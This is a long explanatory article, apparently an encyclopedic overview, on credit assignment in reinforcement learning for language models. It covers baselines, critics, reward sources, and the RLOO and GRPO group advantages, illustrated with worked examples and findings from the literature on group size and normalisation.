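# Credit assignment across groups of sampled responses in reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback

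## What is the credit assignment problem, and where do the rewards come from?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each of many decisions contributed to a result. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to earn more reward. Developers of large language models apply reinforcement learning after a model has learned to imitate text. They sample responses from the model, score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores are based on people's judgements, and usually reinforcement learning from AI feedback when they are based on another model's.

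Suppose a model answers a hard math problem in 2,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). It sets the problem up sensibly, makes a sign error around token 700, corrects it about 300 tokens later, and reaches the right number. A program compares that number with the answer key and returns a score of 1. A teacher would approve of the setup and the correction and mark down the error, but the single score applies to the whole response. The simplest training rule therefore raises the probability of all 2,000 token choices alike, including the sign error.

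*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". Minsky considered giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit. He thought this would work only in machines whose parts were largely independent, and that such machines would be weak problem solvers. Sutton later wrote his doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), on the problem. Temporal credit assignment concerns decisions spread over time. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish it from structural credit assignment, which concerns the individual weights of a neural network, and from the question of which agent in a team deserves the credit.

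### Text as a chain of choices

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model, which maps each state to probabilities for the next token, is the policy. A response is one complete output sampled from the policy.

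These chains can be very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, puts a typical response at about 500 tokens for a grade-school mathematics problem and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for a hard competition problem. A model that browses the web or edits software over many turns routinely uses 100,000 to 500,000 tokens before the result is scored. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task.

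### The REINFORCE gradient and the baseline

The standard starting point for turning scores into updates is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. Its gradient, the direction in which to change the model's weights, is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $J(\theta)$ is the average reward the policy earns. The prompt $x$ comes from a training set, and the policy $\pi_\theta$ produces the response $y$. The reward for that response is $R(x,y)$, and $b$ is the baseline, a reference score. The last factor, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, is the change to the weights that would make this response more probable. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and responses, taken in practice over a batch of samples. A response that scores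 above the baseline becomes more probable and one that scores below it becomes less probable, in proportion to the gap.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The formula multiplies every term by the same number, $R-b$, which is why the sign error gets credit it doesn't deserve. *Back to Basics* (2024) defends this uniform weighting, arguing that because the reward arrives only at the end of the sequence, it may be more appropriate to treat the whole response as a single action than to treat each token as one.

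Subtracting a baseline looks as if it should alter the result, but on average it does not. The gradient of a logarithm satisfies $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$, so for any fixed prompt the baseline contributes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Taking $b$ outside the sum is valid only if $b$ does not depend on which response the policy produced, though it may depend on the prompt. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns that a baseline that breaks this condition biases the gradient and can steer training towards a worse policy.

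The baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. Take a toy policy with one adjustable weight and two possible responses, A and B, each with probability one half. A earns 10 and B earns 9. Let the gradient of the log-probability be +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, as it is for a standard logistic choice. Without a baseline, sampling A gives an update of 10 × 0.5 = +5, and sampling B gives 9 × −0.5 = −4.5. The average is +0.25, a small push towards A, the better response. But each sample produces a large push towards whichever response came up, and half the time that is B. With a baseline of 9.5, sampling A gives (10 − 9.5) × 0.5 = +0.25, and sampling B gives (9 − 9.5) × −0.5 = +0.25. The average is unchanged, and in this example the noise is gone. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) states explicitly that the baseline steadies the gradient estimate but does not change the variance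 of the rewards.

The average reward is the usual baseline, though not quite the best one. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the constant that minimises the variance, a result first proved in 2001. This constant is also an average of the rewards, but it gives more weight to responses with larger squared gradients. In the toy example the two averages are equal. If the policy already chose A four times in five, the mean reward would be 9.8 and the best constant would be 9.2.

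### Value, advantage and critic

The value of a state is the average reward the policy would earn by continuing from there. If the model solves the mathematics problem on 40% of its attempts, the value at the prompt is 0.4. A response's advantage is its reward minus this value. The successful response scored 1, so its advantage is 0.6. A failed response to the same prompt scores 0 and has an advantage of −0.4.

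A partial response also has a value, and these values can be used to tell the error from the correction. Suppose the chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.5 after the sensible setup, falls to 0.2 after the sign error, recovers to 0.6 after the correction, and reaches 1 with the correct final answer. The advantage of each passage is the change in value across it: +0.1 for the setup, −0.3 for the error, +0.4 for the correction and +0.4 for the remainder. These add up to the same 0.6, but the error now has a negative advantage.

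Nobody observes such intermediate values directly, but a critic, or value model, can learn to predict the expected final reward from an unfinished response. The idea goes back to a controller that Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the early 1980s to balance a pole on a moving cart. One component chose the moves, while another learned to evaluate the situation from moment to moment, using only the failure signal. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that popularised RLHF, trains a critic alongside the policy. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this critic is another large language model, which requires additional memory and computing hardware. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) do not need a critic because they estimate a baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt.

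An accurate critic would in theory give the least noisy gradient of these options, but accuracy is hard to achieve. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), which trains critics for models that act over many turns, notes that comparing individual actions reliably remains difficult when the critic learns only from sparse final outcomes.

### Where the score comes from

The mathematics above works for any reward $R$. In practice the reward comes from a reward model, an AI judge or a verifier, and the choice affects what a high reward means.

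Reward models exist because, for most requests, nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Annotators can still say which of two responses they prefer, and Lambert describes such preference data as the proxy that stands in for the missing formula. To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model and add a small output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and response. They then fit those numbers to the recorded preferences with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

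$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reward model's scores for the two responses. Scores of 2 and 1 give a predicted probability of about 73%, and scores of 3 and 1 give about 88%. Fitting adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other.

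Only the difference between scores enters the formula. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predictions, so scores of 102 and 101 predict the same preference as 2 and 1. A reward of 7 is therefore meaningless without another score to compare it with. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, their choices do not determine whether scores for one prompt should be higher than those for another. Subtracting a baseline specific to the prompt removes this arbitrary offset as well as reducing noise.

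Collecting human comparisons is expensive. Developers can reduce the expense by having annotators rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Developers can also replace the annotator with an AI judge, a language model that receives written instructions, the user's request and one or more responses, and returns a score or a preference. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt for such judges, in which the judge must give a short explanation and then a verdict for the first response, the second, or a tie. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore the order and length of the responses, which suggests that both can bias AI judges. Developers can use the verdicts to train a reward model or use them directly in training.

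A verifier is a program that checks the response, for instance by comparing a final answer with a key or running tests on code. It usually returns 1 or 0. Zhang describes a shift towards this kind of reward from 2023 onwards, with DeepSeek-R1 as the prominent case. Its developers showed that GRPO training on mathematics problems, with correctness as the reward, can produce a model that writes long chains of reasoning. A verifier doesn't require a model of human taste, but it works only for tasks with a checkable result. It also checks only that result, so a response that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out still scores 1.

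All of these sources normally supply an outcome reward, a single score for the finished response. Some systems add process rewards, which score intermediate steps. Many RLHF systems also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting model, so the reward in the REINFORCE formula may combine several terms.

### Four questions about credit

Credit assignment in this setting can refer to any of four questions, and a method that answers one may not answer the others.

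A training run draws on thousands of prompts, and some contribute more to learning than others. If the model solves a problem every time, each reward equals the expected one, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. When the results are mixed, the advantage of each whole response indicates whether to reinforce it and how strongly. Assigning credit to prompts and whole responses does not separate the sign error from its correction. To treat them differently, a method has to divide credit among the parts of a response, which can be tokens, reasoning steps or, for an agent, turns.

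Feedback attribution traces a model's behaviour back to its source in training. Suppose the trained model hedges every answer, even to simple factual questions. To remove the hedging, an engineer needs to know which annotators' judgements, which term of the reward or which training episodes produced it. Dividing credit exactly among the tokens of each response would not show this, because the scores themselves may be wrong.

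Even with the question settled, "credit" can refer to different quantities. Zhang cautions against combining predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into one undefined number, and proposes defining credit more strictly as the expected reward after the actual choice minus the expected reward after a stated alternative, with both continuations starting from the same state and following the same rules. A critic whose forecast rises from 0.2 to 0.6 around token 1,000 has predicted that success is now more likely. Establishing that catching the sign error caused the success would require returning to that point, letting the model write something else, and measuring how often it still reached the right answer.

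## How does a group of responses turn rewards into credit?

RLOO and GRPO use the average score of G responses to one prompt as an estimate of that prompt's value. If two of eight attempts at a problem succeed, the model's success rate is probably near 25%, so a correct answer scores about 0.75 more than expected.

The idea predates its use in language models. *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) applied it to a model that learned to plan short tours through 20 cities. Kool and colleagues sampled several tours of the same map and used the other tours as the baseline for each one. The model needed less data to reach the same performance. *Back to Basics* brought this estimator, RLOO, to RLHF five years later.

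### From rewards to advantages

RLOO scores each response against the mean of the others:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

Leaving out the response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, so, as Lambert notes, the gradient estimate stays exactly unbiased.

GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, $\bar R$, which includes the response's own reward. This breaks the independence, but the damage is only a change of scale. The other rewards add up to $G\bar R-R_i$, and substituting that into the RLOO formula gives

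$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=R_i-\frac{G\bar R-R_i}{G-1}=\frac{G}{G-1}\,(R_i-\bar R)$$

Subtracting the full group mean therefore gives the RLOO advantage multiplied by (G−1)/G, which makes it 12.5% smaller for a group of eight. The average gradient keeps its direction, and *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that rescaling the learning rate compensates for the smaller size.

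GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which also changes how much one prompt counts relative to another:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 64 responses per question. A group of eight is easier to follow. Suppose a verifier marks two responses correct and six incorrect:

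| | Each correct response | Each incorrect response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Reward minus group mean | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO advantage | +0.857 | −0.286 |
| GRPO advantage | +1.73 | −0.58 |

RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other seven responses from each response's reward. One of those seven is correct if the response itself is correct, and two are if it is incorrect, so the advantages are 1 − 1/7 and 0 − 2/7. Multiplying the mean-centered rewards, 0.75 and −0.25, by 8/7 gives the same numbers. GRPO divides the mean-centered rewards by their standard deviation, which is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433, in the population form that divides the summed squared deviations by eight. Software that divides by seven instead gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

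### Credits that sum to zero

The two correct responses receive 2 × 0.857 = 1.71 units of credit in total, and the six incorrect ones lose the same amount. The advantages in a group sum to zero under both methods because deviations from a mean cancel. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove this in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* and show that any two responses' advantages are negatively correlated. If one of the six incorrect responses had been correct, the RLOO advantage of each original success would have fallen from 0.857 to 0.714, even though its text and reward were the same.

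Group credit is therefore purely relative: an essay that scores 3 among seven 2s gets exactly the credit of an 8 among seven 7s.

Zhou and colleagues rewrite the gradient in a form that makes the comparison explicit. Before any division by the standard deviation, the leave-one-out gradient for one prompt equals an average over all pairs of responses:

$$\hat g=\binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(R_i-R_j)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)\big]$$

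Each pair of responses raises the probability of the better one and lowers that of the worse one, in proportion to the gap between their rewards. A group of eight has 28 pairs. If two responses are correct, 12 pairs match a success with a failure, and the other 16 contribute nothing because their rewards are equal. If all eight responses earn the same reward, no pair contributes.

### The same credit for every token

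*DeepSeekMath* sets the advantage of every token in a response to that response's normalised reward. Mishra and colleagues call this a "fundamental credit assignment failure" and trace it to the outcome reward. They argue that because the reward arrives only at the end, every token leads to the same total and therefore has the same advantage.

A token's advantage is the final reward minus the value of the text before that token, and this value changes as the response unfolds. The derivation in the paper reaches this expression, then replaces the current value with the value at the prompt. Uniform credit comes from this replacement and doesn't follow from the original expression.

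In the mathematics problem with the sign error, the chance of success was 0.4 at the prompt, 0.5 after the setup, 0.2 after the error and 0.6 after the correction, and the response received a reward of 1. Subtracting the chance of success at the prompt from the reward gives every token a credit of +0.6. Subtracting the chance at the start of each passage instead makes the credit vary between passages, even though the reward still arrives only at the end of the response. The setup gets +0.6, the error +0.5, the correction +0.8 and the remainder +0.4.

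The error still gets positive credit in this sample because this response recovered. Only one in five responses that make the same error succeeds, so the average credit for the error is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. With the prompt's value as the baseline, the average for the error is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, while the average over everything the model might write at that point is 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1. The error is 0.3 below the average choice in both cases. The extra 0.1 is added to every possible continuation, so it cancels from the expected gradient. Uniform credit therefore pushes the model in the right direction on average, but it often pushes the wrong way in a single sample, so training needs more samples to average out the noise.

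The same reasoning applies to a second claim in the paper, about tasks with a reward after each of several turns. Mishra and colleagues compare GRPO's credit at turn $h$ with the true advantage and find an error of

$$\text{Bias}_h=\sum_{h'=1}^{h-1}r_{h'}+v(s_h)-v(s_0)$$

where $r_{h'}$ is the reward at an earlier turn, $v(s_h)$ is the value of the current state and $v(s_0)$ is the value at the start. They conclude that GRPO is "inherently a single-turn method". The formula correctly describes the error in the advantage estimate. But every term in it has its value before the agent acts at turn $h$. If the agent has already collected three points, GRPO adds three to the credit of whatever it does next, good or bad. Such a quantity cancels from the expected gradient just as a prompt-specific baseline does, as the paper's own section on baselines and lecture notes from Stanford CS229, a machine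 learning course, both prove. So the error adds noise to the gradient rather than bias, at least before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The noise may well grow with the number of turns, which would be a practical reason to want a better baseline in long tasks.

### Probability ratios and clipping

Equal advantages don't always lead to equal updates. Sampling is expensive, so developers often split one large batch of responses into mini-batches and update the policy after each. By the second mini-batch, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. GRPO handles the mismatch with a device from PPO, the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability at the time of sampling:

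$$w_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}$$

For each token, training maximises

$$\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where the clip function holds the ratio inside a range around 1. Take $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a token that had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it. If the advantage is positive, the token pushes its own probability up until it reaches 0.12. Beyond that the expression is flat, its gradient is zero, and the token stops contributing. If the advantage is negative, the cut-off is 0.08. Clipping acts only in the direction of the credit, so if updates from other text have dragged a well-credited token down to 0.05, it keeps its upward push.

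Inside the permitted range, the ratio also weights each token's gradient. The gradient of $w_{i,t}A_i$ is $w_{i,t}A_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, so a token whose probability has risen since sampling gets more weight. Immediately after sampling, all the ratios are 1 and the update is the same as in plain REINFORCE. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per round of sampling, so clipping did not affect its results. *Back to Basics* found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in its PPO runs and that removing it, if anything, helped slightly. Those runs used models of about 7 billion parameters, and the policy changed slowly between updates.

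Clipping matters more when developers reuse large batches of long responses. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the token-level ratio then does harm. Reweighting samples from an old distribution to stand for a new one works by averaging over many samples. GRPO has only one sampled token at each position, so in their view the weights correct nothing and add noise that builds up over a long response. Their method, GSPO, takes the ratio over the whole response instead:

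$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response, so $s_i$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO weights every token in the response by $s_i$ and clips the response as a whole, so credit within a response is even more uniform than under GRPO.

Because $s_i$ is an average over hundreds of tokens, it moves very little, so its permitted range has to be tiny. Zheng and colleagues let it fall 0.0003 below 1 or rise 0.0004 above it. In the GRPO runs they compared, the limits for token ratios were 0.2 and 0.27. If one token in a 1,000-token response doubles in probability and the rest don't change, the sequence ratio becomes $2^{1/1000}$, or about 1.0007, which is above the upper limit. If the response has a positive advantage, GSPO then discards all 1,000 tokens, while GRPO would discard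 only the token that doubled.

GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, but for the same compute it reached higher training accuracy and better scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks. The model in these experiments was a mixture of experts, which routes each token through a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. After each update, roughly 10% of the experts active for a given response changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate. To train properly, GRPO needed a workaround that replayed the old routing, which GSPO did not require.

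It is less clear that the new ratio causes the improvement. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a small test with a model of the same type, in which the researchers kept the sequence-level clipping but removed the ratio as a weight. The learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped. This suggests that GSPO helps because it drops responses that the policy has drifted away from, and that the reweighting is unnecessary.

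Averaging can also hide drift. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that large local changes may cancel in the sequence ratio and still disturb the update. If one token doubles in probability and a later one halves, $s_i$ is 1, but the text between them follows a prefix that is twice as likely under the current policy as under the old one.

### How varied is the signal from one group?

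If all the tokens in a response share one advantage, each response contributes a single direction to the update, scaled by its credit. Mishra and colleagues measured how different these contributions are. They trained Nemotron-4B, a model from NVIDIA, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using groups of 2, 4 and 8 and three random seeds. Every 50 updates, they recorded each response's contribution to the gradient in selected layers, stacked the contributions as the rows of a matrix, and computed the effective rank from the matrix's singular values $\sigma_k$:

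$$r_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_k\sigma_k\big)^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}$$

The result is 1 if all the contributions lie along one line, and the number of responses if they are equally strong and perpendicular to one another. It was about 2 for all three group sizes. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the extra responses in a larger group refine two existing directions without adding new ones.

This small test used one model, one easy dataset and three group sizes, and the paper gives the ranks only as "~2". Two rows cannot have a rank above 2, so only the groups of four and eight can support the claim of an upper limit. The paper's abstract attributes the low rank to the zero-sum property, but that can't fully explain it, because multiplying eight independent rows by non-zero numbers leaves them independent, whether or not the numbers sum to zero. Elsewhere the paper suggests, plausibly, that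 responses to the same prompt share so much structure that their gradients cluster, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Larger groups can still help when the rank is 2. An update adds the rows into one vector, and more responses can make that vector more accurate even if they all resemble one another. In the same runs, models trained with larger groups learned faster.

### How large should a group be?

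A larger group gives a steadier baseline and is more likely to contain both successes and failures. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the share of groups in which every response gets the same reward is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls this share the silent-group rate. At a success rate of 25%, it is 62.5% for groups of two, 10% for groups of eight and 1% for groups of sixteen. But eight samples could also be split into four groups of two, each on a different prompt. On average, 1.5 of those four groups would contain both successes and failures, compared with 0.9 for the single group of eight. A fixed sampling budget therefore requires a choice between sampling more responses per prompt and covering more prompts.

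Estimating the baseline takes few samples. Zhou and colleagues compared gradient estimates on 500 arithmetic questions with those from an ideal baseline, the model's true success rate on each question. With eight responses per question, the error was close to that of the ideal baseline, and with 32 or 64 the two were almost indistinguishable.

They also derive a best group size. With $B$ prompts per update, their bound on the final policy's shortfall depends on

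$$\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG^2}$$

where the constants depend on the model and data. If the number of responses $BG$ is fixed, larger groups mean fewer prompts, so the first term grows with $G$ while the last one shrinks. The best compromise is $G=\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$, whatever the budget. On GSM8K, with 1,024 responses per update and five runs per setting, groups of 32 did best at every checkpoint except the earliest, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the best size was 64 at the two smaller budgets and 128 at the largest. Each setting had only one run. At the smallest budget, accuracy went from 76.8% to 74.9%, 77.5%, 76.3%, 78.2% and 77.4% as the group size doubled from 4 to 128, a zigzag that looks more like noise than a trend.

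Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found evidence against a fixed best group size in a much larger study, *IsoCompute Playbook*. They used about 120,000 H200 GPU hours on three models, with group sizes from 8 to 2,048. When they held the number of prompts per update at 32, small groups improved fastest at first and then levelled off, and larger groups overtook them as compute grew. The benefit eventually ran out, as groups of 2,048 did not beat groups of 512. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found the same shift towards larger groups over a narrower range, from 4 to 32. Zhou and colleagues' formula does not predict this shift, and they suspect that their own MATH result shifted because the theory does not account for the limited supply of prompts. Overall, the evidence favours a best group size that rises with compute up to some ceiling.

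The effect of group size also depends on problem difficulty. Cheng and colleagues found that larger groups mainly made the model more reliable on problems it initially solved 30–60% of the time, and helped it find rare successes on problems it initially solved at most about 6% of the time. As a rule of thumb, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO* suggests sampling about $1/(8\varepsilon p(1-p))$ responses, where $p$ is the success rate, to come within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the gradient that a very large group would give. For a 10% shortfall, that is 7 responses at a success rate of 25% and 26 at a success rate of 5%.

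*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO does not need large groups. When one response in a group of two succeeds and the other fails, the success gets +1 and the failure −1. This resembles Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The paper reports that groups of two performed on a par with groups of 16, with one-eighth of the samples and over 70% less training time. *Back to Basics* reports a similar pattern for learned rewards. Averaged over its summarisation and dialogue experiments, models trained with RLOO won 61.3% of comparisons with reference answers using groups of two and 61.9% using groups of four.

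Small groups make training less steady. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) tested groups of 2, 4 and 8 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the training objective fluctuated most with groups of two. This fluctuation doesn't necessarily mean a worse final model, and groups of two seem reasonable for a short run on problems the model can often solve. For long runs, or for problems it rarely solves, the experiments by Cheng and colleagues are a strong reason to use larger groups.

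Developers can vary the group size by prompt. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) stops sampling a prompt if the first few responses suggest that the group will all succeed or all fail, and uses the saved compute on new prompts. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) draws more samples for prompts where another attempt seems likely to produce a useful success. At equal compute, this gave about the same single-attempt accuracy as GRPO and a higher chance that at least one of many attempts would be correct.

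## Which prompts and responses does the group method favour?

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives some prompts more influence than others. Most implementations also divide by response length, so responses also differ in influence. Groups in which every response earns the same score have no influence. Researchers disagree about which of these effects distort training.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

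Take a prompt with a right-or-wrong reward and a success rate of $p$. If training only subtracts a baseline, the average gradient for this prompt is $\nabla p$, so a percentage point of improvement counts the same on every prompt. The standard deviation of the reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and dividing by it multiplies the gradient by

$$w(p)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

This weight is 2 at a success rate of 50%, 3.3 at 10% and 7.1 at 2%. It is symmetric around 50%, so a prompt that the model solves 98% of the time also gets 7.1.

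Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that, with very large groups, GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over the prompts instead of the average success rate, because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ is exactly $w(p)$. Raising a prompt's success rate from 2% to 3% therefore adds about 3.2 times as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 51%.

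They also derive the weight for a group of any size. Suppose that $s$ of the other $G-1$ responses are correct, and that the method then gives a credit of $b_s$ to a correct response and $a_s$ to an incorrect one. The average gradient for the prompt is $\kappa(p)\,\nabla p$, with

$$\kappa(p)=\sum_{s=0}^{G-1}(b_s-a_s)\binom{G-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{G-1-s}$$

For a fixed $s$, these credits act like a reward with a gap of $b_s-a_s$ between right and wrong answers, and the constant part cancels as a baseline does. The sum averages this gap over the possible values of $s$. Any such rule with positive gaps changes a prompt's weight but not the direction of its average gradient.

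For GRPO with groups of eight, the formula gives much flatter weights:

| Success rate | Weight, very large group | Weight, group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| 10% | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| 5% | 4.59 | 2.47 |
| 2% | 7.14 | 2.57 |

The weight cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for a group of eight. For a group of this size, improvement at a success rate of 2% therefore counts 1.4 times as much as improvement at 50%, compared with 3.6 times for very large groups.

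Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this weighting a difficulty bias towards questions that are too easy or too hard. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, describe almost the opposite, a bias towards questions of medium difficulty. The two descriptions are compatible, as a comparison of two groups of eight shows:

| | 1 of 8 correct | 4 of 8 correct |
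|---|---|---|
| GRPO credit for each correct response | +2.65 | +1.00 |
| GRPO credit for each incorrect response | −0.38 | −1.00 |
| Total size of the credits, GRPO | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Total size of the credits, no division | 1.75 | 4.0 |

The evenly split group has the larger total with or without division by the standard deviation, which is the pattern Yu and colleagues describe. Dividing raises the lopsided group's total from 44% to 66% of the even group's, and Liu and colleagues object to that shift.

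*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* estimates the size of this effect on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With very large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would contribute 24.7% of the total gradient with the division, up from 13.9% without it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. Both estimates treat each prompt as a separate toy policy with one adjustable weight, so they are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for predicting the numbers for a real model.

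### Should the division stay?

Liu and colleagues remove the division by the group's standard deviation, along with the division by length. Their method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), uses the reward minus the group mean, which equals the RLOO advantage up to a constant factor. They argue that the goal is average accuracy and that weighting questions by difficulty departs from it. Davis and Recht also see no reason to prefer a transformed success rate to the plain one, but they compare the dispute to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification. A model flexible enough to solve every prompt has the same best policy under both objectives, so the choice affects only how training reaches that policy.

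The case for removing the division by the standard deviation is stronger when the reward contains small extra terms. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes training that discourages long answers by multiplying the reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every reasoning token. Suppose all eight responses are correct, four scoring 0.99 and four 0.98. The standard deviation is 0.005, so GRPO gives them credits of +1 and −1, the same as if four had been right and four wrong. Without the division, the credits are +0.005 and −0.005. The paper drops the division so that such groups do not shift training away from harder problems and towards trimming a few tokens.

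Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, make the best case for keeping the division by the standard deviation. Gradient methods can safely take large steps where the objective is nearly flat but need small ones where it curves sharply. In a simplified model, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$. Prompts with success rates near 0% or 100% therefore have little curvature, and dividing by the standard deviation gives them larger steps. The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per question and a policy much simpler than a neural network. Their main convergence result for GRPO also requires that the gradients of different prompts do not interfere. In real training runs, these gradients were nearly independent at the start but not by the end.

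Their experiments partly support the division. On grade-school problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, runs with and without it overlapped for about 100 updates. By update 300, runs with the division led by about 3 percentage points on the easier problems and 7 on the harder ones, and the gap then narrowed. The division also led with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on hard problems, but in a single run. When the model already solved most of the training problems, three runs per method showed no clear difference.

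*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) offers another argument for the division. It measures how far a prompt's reward can move the policy when a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. With raw rewards, the leading term of this measure is proportional to $p(1-p)$. With divided rewards, it is the same for every prompt that the model sometimes solves. The division therefore evens out the scope for learning across prompts, but this result doesn't establish whether training should do so.

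In the simulation in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO*, GRPO, which keeps the division, also did better on hard prompts. It raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 99%, against 88% for Dr. GRPO. However, removing the division at least halves the size of every update, so some of this gap may come from slower learning unless a higher learning rate compensates.

A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. REINFORCE++, a critic-free algorithm from 2025, normalises advantages over the batch, and one variant first subtracts each group's mean. That variant uses the same divisor for every prompt in a batch, so it steadies the size of the updates without favouring prompts of any particular difficulty. The small differences within an all-correct group also stay small as long as other groups in the batch have larger ones.

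In the 7-billion-parameter run on hard problems, Ge and colleagues found that batch-wide division did worse than per-prompt division but better than no division. Per-prompt division also beat batch-wide division in the smaller model. *GPG* (2025) likewise found group normalisation better than batch normalisation on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. These results favour per-prompt division for right-or-wrong rewards on problems of mixed difficulty. They don't cover rewards with small auxiliary terms, where batch-wide division or none looks safer.

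### Why long wrong answers become cheap

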